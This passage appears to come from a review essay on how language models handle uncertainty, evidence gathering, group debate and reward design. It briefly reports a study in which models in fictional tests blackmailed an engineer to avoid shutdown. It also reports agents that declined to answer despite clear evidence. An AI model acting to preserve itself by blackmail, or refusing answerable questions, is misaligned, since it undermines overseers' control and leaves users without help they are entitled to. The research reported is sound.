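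The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information missing from the stated probabilities, even after the probabilities were recalibrated. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. As stated risk rose, decisions moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one. In the other six, they changed too little to show a direction.

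A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. For example, it might round both 27% and 33% to 30% when asked but use the finer figures when deciding, so its decisions would reveal the difference. A sophisticated enough system could also pass insincerely, by reporting false beliefs and acting in line with them.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes, without endorsing, a philosophical view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions, assuming it is rational. On this view, a mismatch between a model's stated probability and its action would suggest that the stated probability misreports the model's belief, not that the action was mistaken. This is a reasonable reading of the medical results, since the decisions carried the extra information. It fits the exam results less well, because unless a model is sure of nearly all its answers, no sensible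 view of the payoffs explains why it would answer the same questions whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100.

Some apparent mismatches between a model's reasoning and its actions are errors in reading the transcript. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the conclusion a model reached in its reasoning with the action it took. A program that searched the text for the conclusion found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini Flash-Lite. When the models labelled their decision explicitly, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up an option that the model mentioned only to reject. This error doesn't affect bets or medical decisions that models state in a fixed format, but it is a good reason to distrust high mismatch rates inferred from free text.

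### Professional-looking data

Something other than the stated probability may often determine what a model does. Aggarwal tested one possibility, the appearance of the evidence. In the share-price experiment, the twelve models received 40 questions, each in four versions with different supplied data. As before, a model commits if it chooses to answer, whatever the probability, instead of searching the web or declining.

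| Supplied with the question | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

A further experiment used 24 new events and invented data. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full panel of real figures. Replacing the technical indicators with figures from an earlier date gave 38.3%, and replacing everything except the asset's name gave 36.8%. Aggarwal calls the 24.5% condition "no panel", but the methods section shows that it included a price, a seven-day change and two indicators, so the full panel's effect is measured relative to that partial data.

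The invented figures looked plausible and agreed with one another, so even an ideal forecaster would have treated real and invented panels alike. The result therefore doesn't show that models are careless about whether data is true. It does rule out the possibility that they answered because the real figures gave them useful information about that particular asset. The models did reject the mismatched panel, where they could see that the data was irrelevant.

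The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the real one and 70.8% with invented indicators. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern at lower rates. Two OpenAI models and Gemma committed nearly every time regardless of the panel, and four models never committed. One of those four was Qwen3.7-plus, but three quarters of its responses were unreadable and were counted as not committing. The commitment rates of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B changed only slightly between panels.

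These differences don't seem to be stable traits. With the real panel in the invented-data experiment, Haiku committed 45.8% of the time and Opus 12.5%. On separate questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Haiku never committed with the full panel and Opus did so 86.1% of the time. The weather questions are also a poor test because their panels included a real rain forecast, and a model that sees a 24% forecast is right to answer 24%.

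The models could recognize an unpredictable question when told to look for one. If they had to classify the question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and they then answered only 0.9% of the questions they had classified this way. A paragraph telling them to make this judgement cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

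### When "52%" is a good answer

The main objection to this experiment concerns its definition of commitment. A client who asks whether a share will rise and hears "52%" learns that the chances are nearly even and, unlike a client given an empty hedge, can use the answer in a calculation. For example, an even-money bet with a 52% chance of winning earns an average of 4 cents per dollar, so a fee of 5 cents per dollar would make it lose money on average. If the true chance is 50%, saying 52% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

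If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count as commitment, the commitment rate with the full panel was 7.5%. The rate for the bare question was at most 6.5%, because only 6.5% of responses answered it at all. On this stricter measure, the panel raised commitment by between 1 and 7.5 percentage points, far less than the headline 47.5.

Aggarwal replies that the answers scored worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25. But forecasts that average 7.7 points from 50% should score only about 0.256 if they are right half the time. Most of the remaining gap came from forecasts that pointed the wrong way. When models gave a rise a 55% to 65% chance, prices rose only 35.3% of the time. The models mostly followed recent trends and agreed with one another, so 40 cases from one period can't show whether they would keep being wrong or were unlucky in that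 market.

The evidence that the models' beliefs stayed the same while their actions changed is also weaker than it seems. The response format asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer, so the average distance of 4.7 points for the bare question seems to come from about 31 of 480 responses. When models declined to answer, they may have assigned different probabilities, or none.

Even if the objection is right, an uninformative panel changed which option the models chose. How much this matters depends on how the answer is used. A client who reads "52%" loses little, but if a trading program buys whenever the agent answers "higher", the 54.0% is the figure to worry about. In that case, the developer could either train the agent to decline or have the program check the probability before buying.

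### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal tried the first option, training Qwen2.5-3B, a tiny model by current standards, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Each case came with written reasoning and the correct decision. Half of the unpredictable cases included an impressive but useless panel of data. Aggarwal paired these with cases whose panel contained the answer, so that the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw data.

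On the 40 share-price questions, the trained model never committed at any level of evidence, though with so few cases the true commitment rate could still be as high as 8.8%. The model also declined most unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, but these results varied between training runs. It still answered questions whose answer was on the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a given value.

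The model might have learned a shortcut, such as refusing every question about the future. To check, Aggarwal asked it about future events it could calculate, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and about present facts it couldn't see, such as the result of a covered die. The model declined none of the 48 questions about the future and all 54 about the present.

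The models' habit of declining unpredictable questions could disappear when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, with no room for reasoning. The habit can be measured as the share of unpredictable questions a model declined minus the share of answerable ones it declined. With room for reasoning, this difference was 62 to 100 percentage points on cryptocurrency across the six main training runs. Without it, the difference fell to 0 in all three subjects for one run but stayed at 83 or above for another. Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8% across all the trained versions.

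In the main runs, the model mostly ran pointless web searches instead of declining, and it rarely committed. A variant trained without the 24 sports examples did worse. In one run, it answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, with probabilities an average of 18.5 points away from 50%, which is more confident than the large models had been with the full panel.

Aggarwal concludes that the training works only when the model has room to reason. This explains some of the results, but the original share-price prompt asked for the decision before a one-sentence reason, and a model that writes from left to right can't base its decision on a reason it hasn't written yet. Some other feature of the prompt, such as its wording or the number of options, may also have mattered.

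The training answers also contained only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. In the format without reasoning, the main versions averaged 84.0% confidence on answerable questions but got 57.2% right. The trained model sometimes gives figures in between, but it learned to refuse unpredictable questions. A developer who wanted it to answer "52%" instead would need different training examples.

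## Do agents stay open to other explanations during a long task?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the evidence and the model only had to interpret it. An agent on a long task chooses much of its own evidence. If the coding agent suspects cause A, it will probably search for A's error message and open the files that A would affect. Even if everything it finds is accurate and it weighs each item correctly, it can miss cause B because it never looked where B would leave a trace.

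The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in people in 1960 with a guessing game. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to work it out. Someone who suspected "each number is two more than the last" and proposed 8, 10, 12 heard "yes", because the real rule was any three increasing numbers. That triple fits both rules, so the answer couldn't show which was right. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

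Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models a version of this game with many different rules and up to 45 turns. They divided the number of tests that did not fit the model's current guess by the number that did. Among Wason's participants, this ratio had averaged 1.79 for those whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. No model came close to 1.79. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73% of its games.

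### Longer reasoning and the choice of tests

Reasoning before each turn made models better at the game, but not by improving their tests. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how well players gather evidence separately from how well they draw conclusions from it. Their game has four buttons. Three show red half the time, and the fourth shows red 90% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then says which one is the odd one out. A perfect player wins 67.8% of games. To split a player's losses, the researchers calculated how often the player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the results it saw. The gap between that rate and the perfect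 player's is due to badly chosen presses, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual win rate is due to bad conclusions.

In eight models, longer reasoning cut the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Several models drew conclusions as well as people did, or better, but every model was worse than people at choosing presses. The models also differed less in how they pressed than in how they drew conclusions, so longer reasoning may have had less room to improve the presses.

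The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the available button that seems most likely to be the odd one. This resembles the habit that misleads people in Wason's game, but here a press can produce evidence against the agent's guess. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the odd one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An agent can therefore reasonably test its leading hypothesis first, as long as the result could count against it.

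### Which document came first

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on searches in 1,000 invented worlds. Each world had 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. An agent could run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with nine-word snippets, or open one document in full. Because the researchers knew which answer each document supported, they could see whether evidence against a wrong answer appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent then answered.

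For one question, the agent had to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the right answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always held one document for each name and one irrelevant document, and the agent could make three calls. The researchers ran each world twice, swapping the positions of the two relevant documents. The table shows how many more wrong answers models gave when the wrong document came first, how often they declined to choose in both orders combined, and, when the right document was listed below the wrong one, how often they opened it and still answered wrongly.

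| Model | Rise in wrong answers (points) | Declined to choose | Wrong after opening the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 0% of 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 69% of 193 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 34% of 165 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 66% of 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 41% of 198 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 22% of 159 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 12% of 175 |
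| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 16% of 190 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 4% of 192 |

The tenth model, Fable 5, returned too many empty responses to show which way the order affected it.

These effects are large, but even a slight preference for the top result could produce them. An agent that uses one call to search and two to open documents sees one document for each name. When the evidence is that evenly balanced, a slight preference can decide the answer every time. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the first-listed name roughly 70% of the time, whichever name it was. Real search engines are designed to list better pages first, so the preference may do little harm in ordinary searches.

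When the researchers instead supplied all five relevant documents in full, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points. Xiao and Yu suggest that models are more sensitive to order when they search for themselves. That may be true, but the comparison also changed the balance of evidence, from one document for each name to three for one name and two for the other. With all five documents, GLM-5 never gave the wrong name and Luna almost never did, leaving almost no errors for order to affect. Supplying just one document for each name, without a search, would be a fairer test.

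The refusals also need careful interpretation. In one run, Haiku 4.5 opened one short record supporting each name and answered that the sources conflicted, which is defensible. The runs with all five documents are stronger evidence of excessive caution, because GLM-5 still declined to choose in 67% of them and Luna in 33%. The graders counted a hedged preference as a choice, so "probably Ashdown, by three records to two" would have been enough.

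### Not looking and not being moved

The last column of the table distinguishes agents that gave the wrong name without opening the right document from those that opened it and still gave the wrong name. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs and never gave the wrong name in those runs. In the other 142, it was wrong 43% of the time, or 37% after the researchers removed some scoring errors. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document but still usually gave the wrong name. Telling an agent to read more might therefore help Opus 5 here, but it could hardly help Sol. The comparison between Opus 5's runs with and without the right document is only suggestive, because Opus 5 chose when to open it and may have done so when it already had doubts.

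The same model can show either fault, depending on the task. In another set of worlds, three contemporary first-hand records named the right author of a work and three later records named the wrong one. A user suggested the wrong author, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. Sol's accuracy was 42 points lower than in runs without a suggestion. But in the 66 runs where it opened a document supporting the right author, it never gave the wrong one. The suggestion had affected its searches, and documents supporting the right author appeared in its results in only 35% of runs, down from 76%.

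The cause may simply be that Sol put the suggested name into 68% of its queries, up from 15%, and a keyword search favours documents that contain the words in the query. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Sol was looking for support or just copying the user's words. But Sol seems to have accepted the contrary evidence once it read it, probably because a first-hand record is a better source than a later one. It had no such reason to prefer one name when it read the symposium documents.

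Two other models failed at other stages. Qwen3-Next lost 34 points of accuracy, mainly because it stopped opening contrary documents that still appeared in its results. MiniMax lost 21.5 points, and it followed the user's suggestion in 45% of the runs where it had opened a contrary document. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

Some of this may be reasonable trust in the user. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, depending on the model. When the researchers asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's improvement was statistically clear. The models knew nothing about these fictional people, so their guesses may have been too uninformed to influence the search. The experiment is therefore better evidence of deference to users than of attachment to a first idea.

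Xiao and Yu then told some of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. The table shows the effect when the user had suggested the wrong author.

| Model | Change in runs that opened contrary evidence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
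| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

The instruction worked well for models that had not been opening contrary evidence. GLM-5 already opened such evidence nearly every time it appeared, so the instruction must have changed how the model used it. MiniMax read more contrary evidence but became less accurate, and the study doesn't establish why. An instruction to read at least one source for each candidate lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points. A developer who checked only whether agents had read both sides would have counted MiniMax's result as an improvement.

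### Following a dead end

An agent's earlier steps stay in the text it reads before choosing its next step. To test how this affects agents, Xiao and Yu gave them a made-up history of ten steps along a trail that led nowhere, then allowed them twelve more calls. One question asked which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The useful trail went through the curator's delegation, but the made-up history followed the organizing committee. An agent counted as having changed direction if any of its later searches returned mostly documents from the useful trail. In other runs, the history was just as long but contained only irrelevant searches.

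Qwen3-Next changed direction in every run without a history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Most of the drop therefore came from the history's content, not its length. Seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to change direction after the dead end than after the irrelevant history, and for MiniMax the dead end made no difference. These figures may overstate the problem, because the prompt after the dead end asked the agent to continue "from where you left off", which sounds like an instruction to keep pursuing the same explanation.

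Whether the prompt described the earlier steps as the agent's own work or as another assistant's notes made no detectable difference. Chamberlin thought that investigators cling to an explanation because it is their own, but these agents seem to have continued the line of investigation in the prompt regardless of who had supposedly started it.

### Longer investigations in medicine and science

A few calls in a tiny fictional world do not closely resemble a long task. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds, in which the models had to request every test result themselves. Of the 323 runs that began with a wrong or only partly right diagnosis, 34.4% ended with a fully right one. The paper interprets this as a sign that models stick to their first diagnosis.

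However, of the 307 runs that began with the right diagnosis, only 49.2% ended with it. Starting with the right diagnosis raised the chance of ending with it by just 15 points, less than one would expect if models stuck with their first diagnosis. The last round required a more exact diagnosis, including the genetic subtype, and most of the runs that got worse still named the right broad disease.

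The drop in information-seeking is clearer. Models obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, although that round contained the genetic findings that guide treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information were also more accurate overall (correlation 0.69). Models varied in how often they corrected early mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or partly right first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next corrected one of 14.

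*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. The agent never revised a belief in 71%, and it revised one after contrary evidence in only 26%. Some of this may be harmless, because an agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise. Agents also left evidence unused more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that called for testing hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the transcripts and was also one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b.

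A better test changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes with it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with data on gene activity in single cells. They deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, and then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer.

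On 18 such questions, agents running on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. In just 41% of cases, they gave the right answer, reacted when the researchers removed the evidence for it, and also followed the data when the researchers reversed it. Hiding the gene names on ten of the tasks raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but they often gave more weight to what they already knew about the genes.

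That isn't always a fault. A biologist whose data contradicted a well-known marker might also suspect a mix-up in the files. The agents' behaviour is harder to excuse when the evidence was missing, because they could have passed that part of the test just by saying the data didn't support an answer.

### Signs of settling inside the model

A developer might hope to detect that an agent has settled on an interpretation while it is still working on the task. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to research using a search tool. They compared the model's activations at the fourth step across the ten runs, and they call similar activations "representational commitment". They measured the stability of the model's behaviour mainly by how much the number of steps varied between runs.

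Runs with similar activations varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). The researchers found the same pattern in two other models and, more strongly, on a second set of questions. But runs that have read the same documents will have similar activations. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted variation in length better (−0.63), and once the researchers accounted for it, activations added almost nothing. On the harder half of the questions, the relationship almost disappeared (−0.02).

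Similar activations also did not mean that the answer was right. The average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

Despite the study's title, Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they didn't observe premature commitment in the sense of ignoring later evidence. Ten runs could have similar activations because all of them keep the same two hypotheses open. The measure may still help a developer decide where to spend effort. From three unfinished runs, a simple classifier could distinguish questions with stable behaviour from those with variable behaviour fairly well, scoring 0.81 where guessing would score 0.5.

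The researchers also told the agent, partway through, to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its runs then varied 28% less in length than runs given a neutral passage of the same length, but not significantly less than runs with no added text. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% with no added text, so they found no sign that asking for commitment improves accuracy.

### When a group agrees too early

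Developers sometimes have several agents debate a question, hoping that one will catch another's mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines such debates among small and mid-sized open models. In the first round, each agent answered alone. The agents then saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own, in most tasks for up to four more rounds. Among 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, 59.6% showed premature consensus, in which agents agree before they have properly checked the evidence. Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw the others' answers.

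In six kinds of non-coding task, premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. But the labelling may account for much of this gap. The labelling model was told which debates had failed and had to explain why, while it labelled the successful ones without being told the outcome.

In a separate sample of 304 debates, a model labelled debates that had reached right and wrong answers to the same questions, without knowing which answers were right. It found premature consensus in 134 debates, with almost equal numbers reaching right and wrong answers. Early agreement is therefore common in these groups, but it may not be what makes them fail, since a group can agree too early on the right answer, just as a coding agent can patch the right cause without checking it.

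Debate also corrected wrong majorities more often than it overturned right ones. Across the same six kinds of task, the initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and about a third of those groups ended up right. Only 9% of groups with a right initial majority ended up wrong. Debate improved on the initial majority in every kind of task except ethics, where groups abandoned a right majority in 12% of debates and corrected a wrong one in 3%. But agents who started with the right answer in a minority lost the argument more often (13.5% of debates) than they changed the group's answer (5.8%).

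Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and minorities with the right answer lost to the majority more often. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4% and made premature consensus less common.

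## What do developers ask for, and what do their rewards teach?

Developers influence how a model handles conflicting evidence in two main ways. They train it towards a written description of how they want it to behave, and they reward it for doing well on tasks. The rewards can teach habits that developers warn against in the description.

### When to ask and when to guess

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, with sample answers marked as compliant or as violations. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully meet these aims.

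OpenAI wanted the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question when a request is unclear. The model should first try to fill the gap from context, files or a web search, and ask only if it is still unsure. It should usually make an attempt and tell the user what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous.

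If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, for example, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" first counts as a violation. But if a user asks for the roster of "the giants", which could mean either of two American teams or a Japanese one, the model should ask which, unless it remembers that the user supports one of them.

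Some simple arithmetic fits both examples, although OpenAI gives no formula. A question always takes one extra exchange. A guess with a stated assumption takes an extra exchange only if it is wrong, but the user has then also read a useless answer. If reading that answer is as much trouble as *r* exchanges and the guess is right with probability *p*, guessing is better when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) < 1.

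If the model has an 80% chance of being right, it should guess as long as a useless answer is less trouble than four exchanges. At 40%, it should guess only if a useless answer is less trouble than two thirds of an exchange.

This assumes that the user will notice a wrong assumption and can easily correct it, which is often untrue when an agent takes actions. OpenAI therefore wanted agents to prefer reversible steps, and to back up data or do a trial run before irreversible ones. For example, an agent following this guidance would offer to archive old promotional emails when asked to delete them. If an agent still didn't know what the user would prefer, it should make assumptions that would be acceptable "across plausible scenarios". The backup and the compromise patch in the coding example follow this guidance.

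OpenAI also warned that too many confirmation requests could teach users to approve everything automatically, and the requests don't protect users who approve them without reading.

Most of these rules concern uncertainty about what the user wants. A user who reports a bug usually doesn't know whether the cause is A or B, so the agent has to investigate instead of asking.

### Putting doubt into words

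OpenAI's rule of thumb was that a model should mention its uncertainty whenever that would or should change what the user does. OpenAI ranked results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

It also ruled out at least one kind of empty hedge. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A model breaks the rules if it replies that the reason is "hard to say" and all speculation, but complies if it gives two possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them.

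By default, however, models were to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and to give percentages only if the user or developer asked for numbers. Such phrases are natural in conversation, but a doctor who reads "I think it's appendicitis" can't tell whether that means a probability of 55% or 90%.

OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then. An update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision on 29 October reorganized the document around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The release notes for that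 revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), add that OpenAI revised the guidance on side effects, adjusted some default behaviours and retired most of the detailed guidance on style. The 2025 rules on wording are therefore not a reliable guide to what OpenAI wants now.

The general approach seems to have changed less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Conflicting evidence produces many such cases.

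### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company also trains its model, Claude, to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. The paper treats a model's ability to recognize and act on its own uncertainty as a safety feature, alongside permissions and human oversight.

The two companies differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's 2025 rules favoured making an attempt and warned against trivial questions, while Anthropic stresses that pausing is a safeguard. But OpenAI also wanted models to confirm before taking potentially harmful steps that went beyond a clear request, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions.

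Anthropic has also studied how to train a model towards a written description of its character and values, such as the constitution it wrote for Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional tests, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar situations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant only advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

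These tests involved ethics, not uncertain evidence. If the result carries over, a model trained on thousands of answers containing "I'm not sure" may learn little more than to use the phrase on similar questions. Examples that explain why the evidence leaves two diagnoses open, and what to do about it, might work better.

### One point for the right answer

Much of a model's training rewards results instead. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining.

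Suppose the model believes that a patient has a 60% chance of appendicitis and a 40% chance of a kidney stone, and it must name one. If it names appendicitis with probability *r*, its average reward is

0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.4 + 0.2*r*.

A model that answers in proportion to its beliefs earns 0.52, and one that always answers "appendicitis" earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes *r* towards 1. It would do the same with beliefs of 51% and 49%, but more slowly.

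Pretraining has the opposite effect. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so it favours accurate probabilities. The table compares the two for this patient.

| Probability of naming appendicitis | Average reward (higher is better) | Average pretraining penalty (lower is better) |
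|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 1.85 |

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show this kind of change. On multiple-choice questions, its probabilities for the answer letters were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The measurements cover a single model from 2023, and its training included more than right-or-wrong rewards.

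Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which slows the drift towards a single answer. In this example, if the penalty has weight *β*, the best policy multiplies the original odds by e^(0.2/*β*). A model that started at odds of 60 to 40 would name appendicitis 65% of the time with a *β* of 1, and 92% of the time with a *β* of 0.1.

The argument applies only to the final answer. A model can consider both diagnoses in its reasoning, then answer appendicitis and still get the full expected reward of 0.60. If it can order a test that reveals the cause, and the reward subtracts nothing for testing, ordering the test raises its expected reward to 1. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore don't explain by themselves why agents skip useful checks. Limits on the number of steps might explain it, as might training tasks in which the first guess is usually right.

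The same rewards encourage recklessness. If a failed patch and no patch both earn 0, an agent gets more reward on average by trying a patch with a 5% chance of success, even if failure would corrupt the database.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Public tests have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but judging by its grading guide, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

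Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The second model scores 76 and the first scores 70, although the second has made 24 false statements. A company that picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses, even if nobody there wants a model that guesses.

The test scores alone don't show how much of models' guessing comes from this selection. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining also produces false statements, even from entirely true text. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

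They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Someone who saw all three would know that the model was guessing, but an ordinary user sees only one.

Their remedy is to state in each question the decision threshold *t*, which they call a confidence target, and the matching penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) They want this rule applied in the established tests, because a few special tests for false statements would leave the main rankings unchanged.

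Stating the target makes comparisons fairer, because one model can then be the best at every target. If the target is hidden, a cautious model scores best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low.

But stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough to change models' behaviour. In the exam experiment by Wang and colleagues, models saw the penalty and kept answering, so developers might have to train them to respond to it.

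Even a model that follows its confidence target could give the doctor too little information. If it assigns appendicitis a 60% probability and the target is 75%, its best response is "I don't know", which leaves out all its estimates about the patient. Training it to report those estimates would require a reward that also scores the stated probabilities.

### Where empty hedges might come from

Models also give vague answers, which is odd if rewards favour a confident guess. One possible reason is that many answers cannot be checked automatically, so developers often train on preferences instead. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then reward the language model for answers the second model rates highly.

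*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. This is plausible when raters can't spot the errors.

But raters who do spot errors, and strongly dislike them, could end up rewarding vagueness. Suppose a confident answer scores 1 if right and -2 if wrong, while a vague answer that covers every possibility always scores 0.3. If a model is 70% sure, the confident answer has an expected score of only 0.1, so the vague one is rewarded more. If raters also give 0.3 to "70% appendicitis, 30% a stone, and call the surgeon now", the model gets no extra reward for including the probabilities and the recommendation.

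Training for caution can have a similar effect, as OpenAI's ranking of outcomes illustrates. OpenAI doesn't present the ranking as a reward, but a developer who used it as one would have to assign a number to each outcome, and the habits the model learned would depend on those numbers.

| Result | Equal steps | Heavy penalty for a confident mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 1 | 0.8 |
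| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −0.4 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −2 |

With equal steps, hedging is never the single best choice. The model should answer confidently when its chance of being right is above 50% and stay silent when it is below. With the heavier penalty, it should hedge whenever that chance is between 33% and 89%. The doctor would then learn little from "it might be appendicitis", since it could mean 40% or 85%.

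These calculations show how empty hedges could arise, but not how often training produces them. The nearest experimental evidence is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues got a drop from 22% to 15% by simply selecting training examples of good behaviour, and an even worse result when they selected examples using the model that predicted human preferences. They think the preference model of that time judged good conduct poorly in those situations. This shows that preference scores can favour the wrong examples, but not that they favour vague ones.

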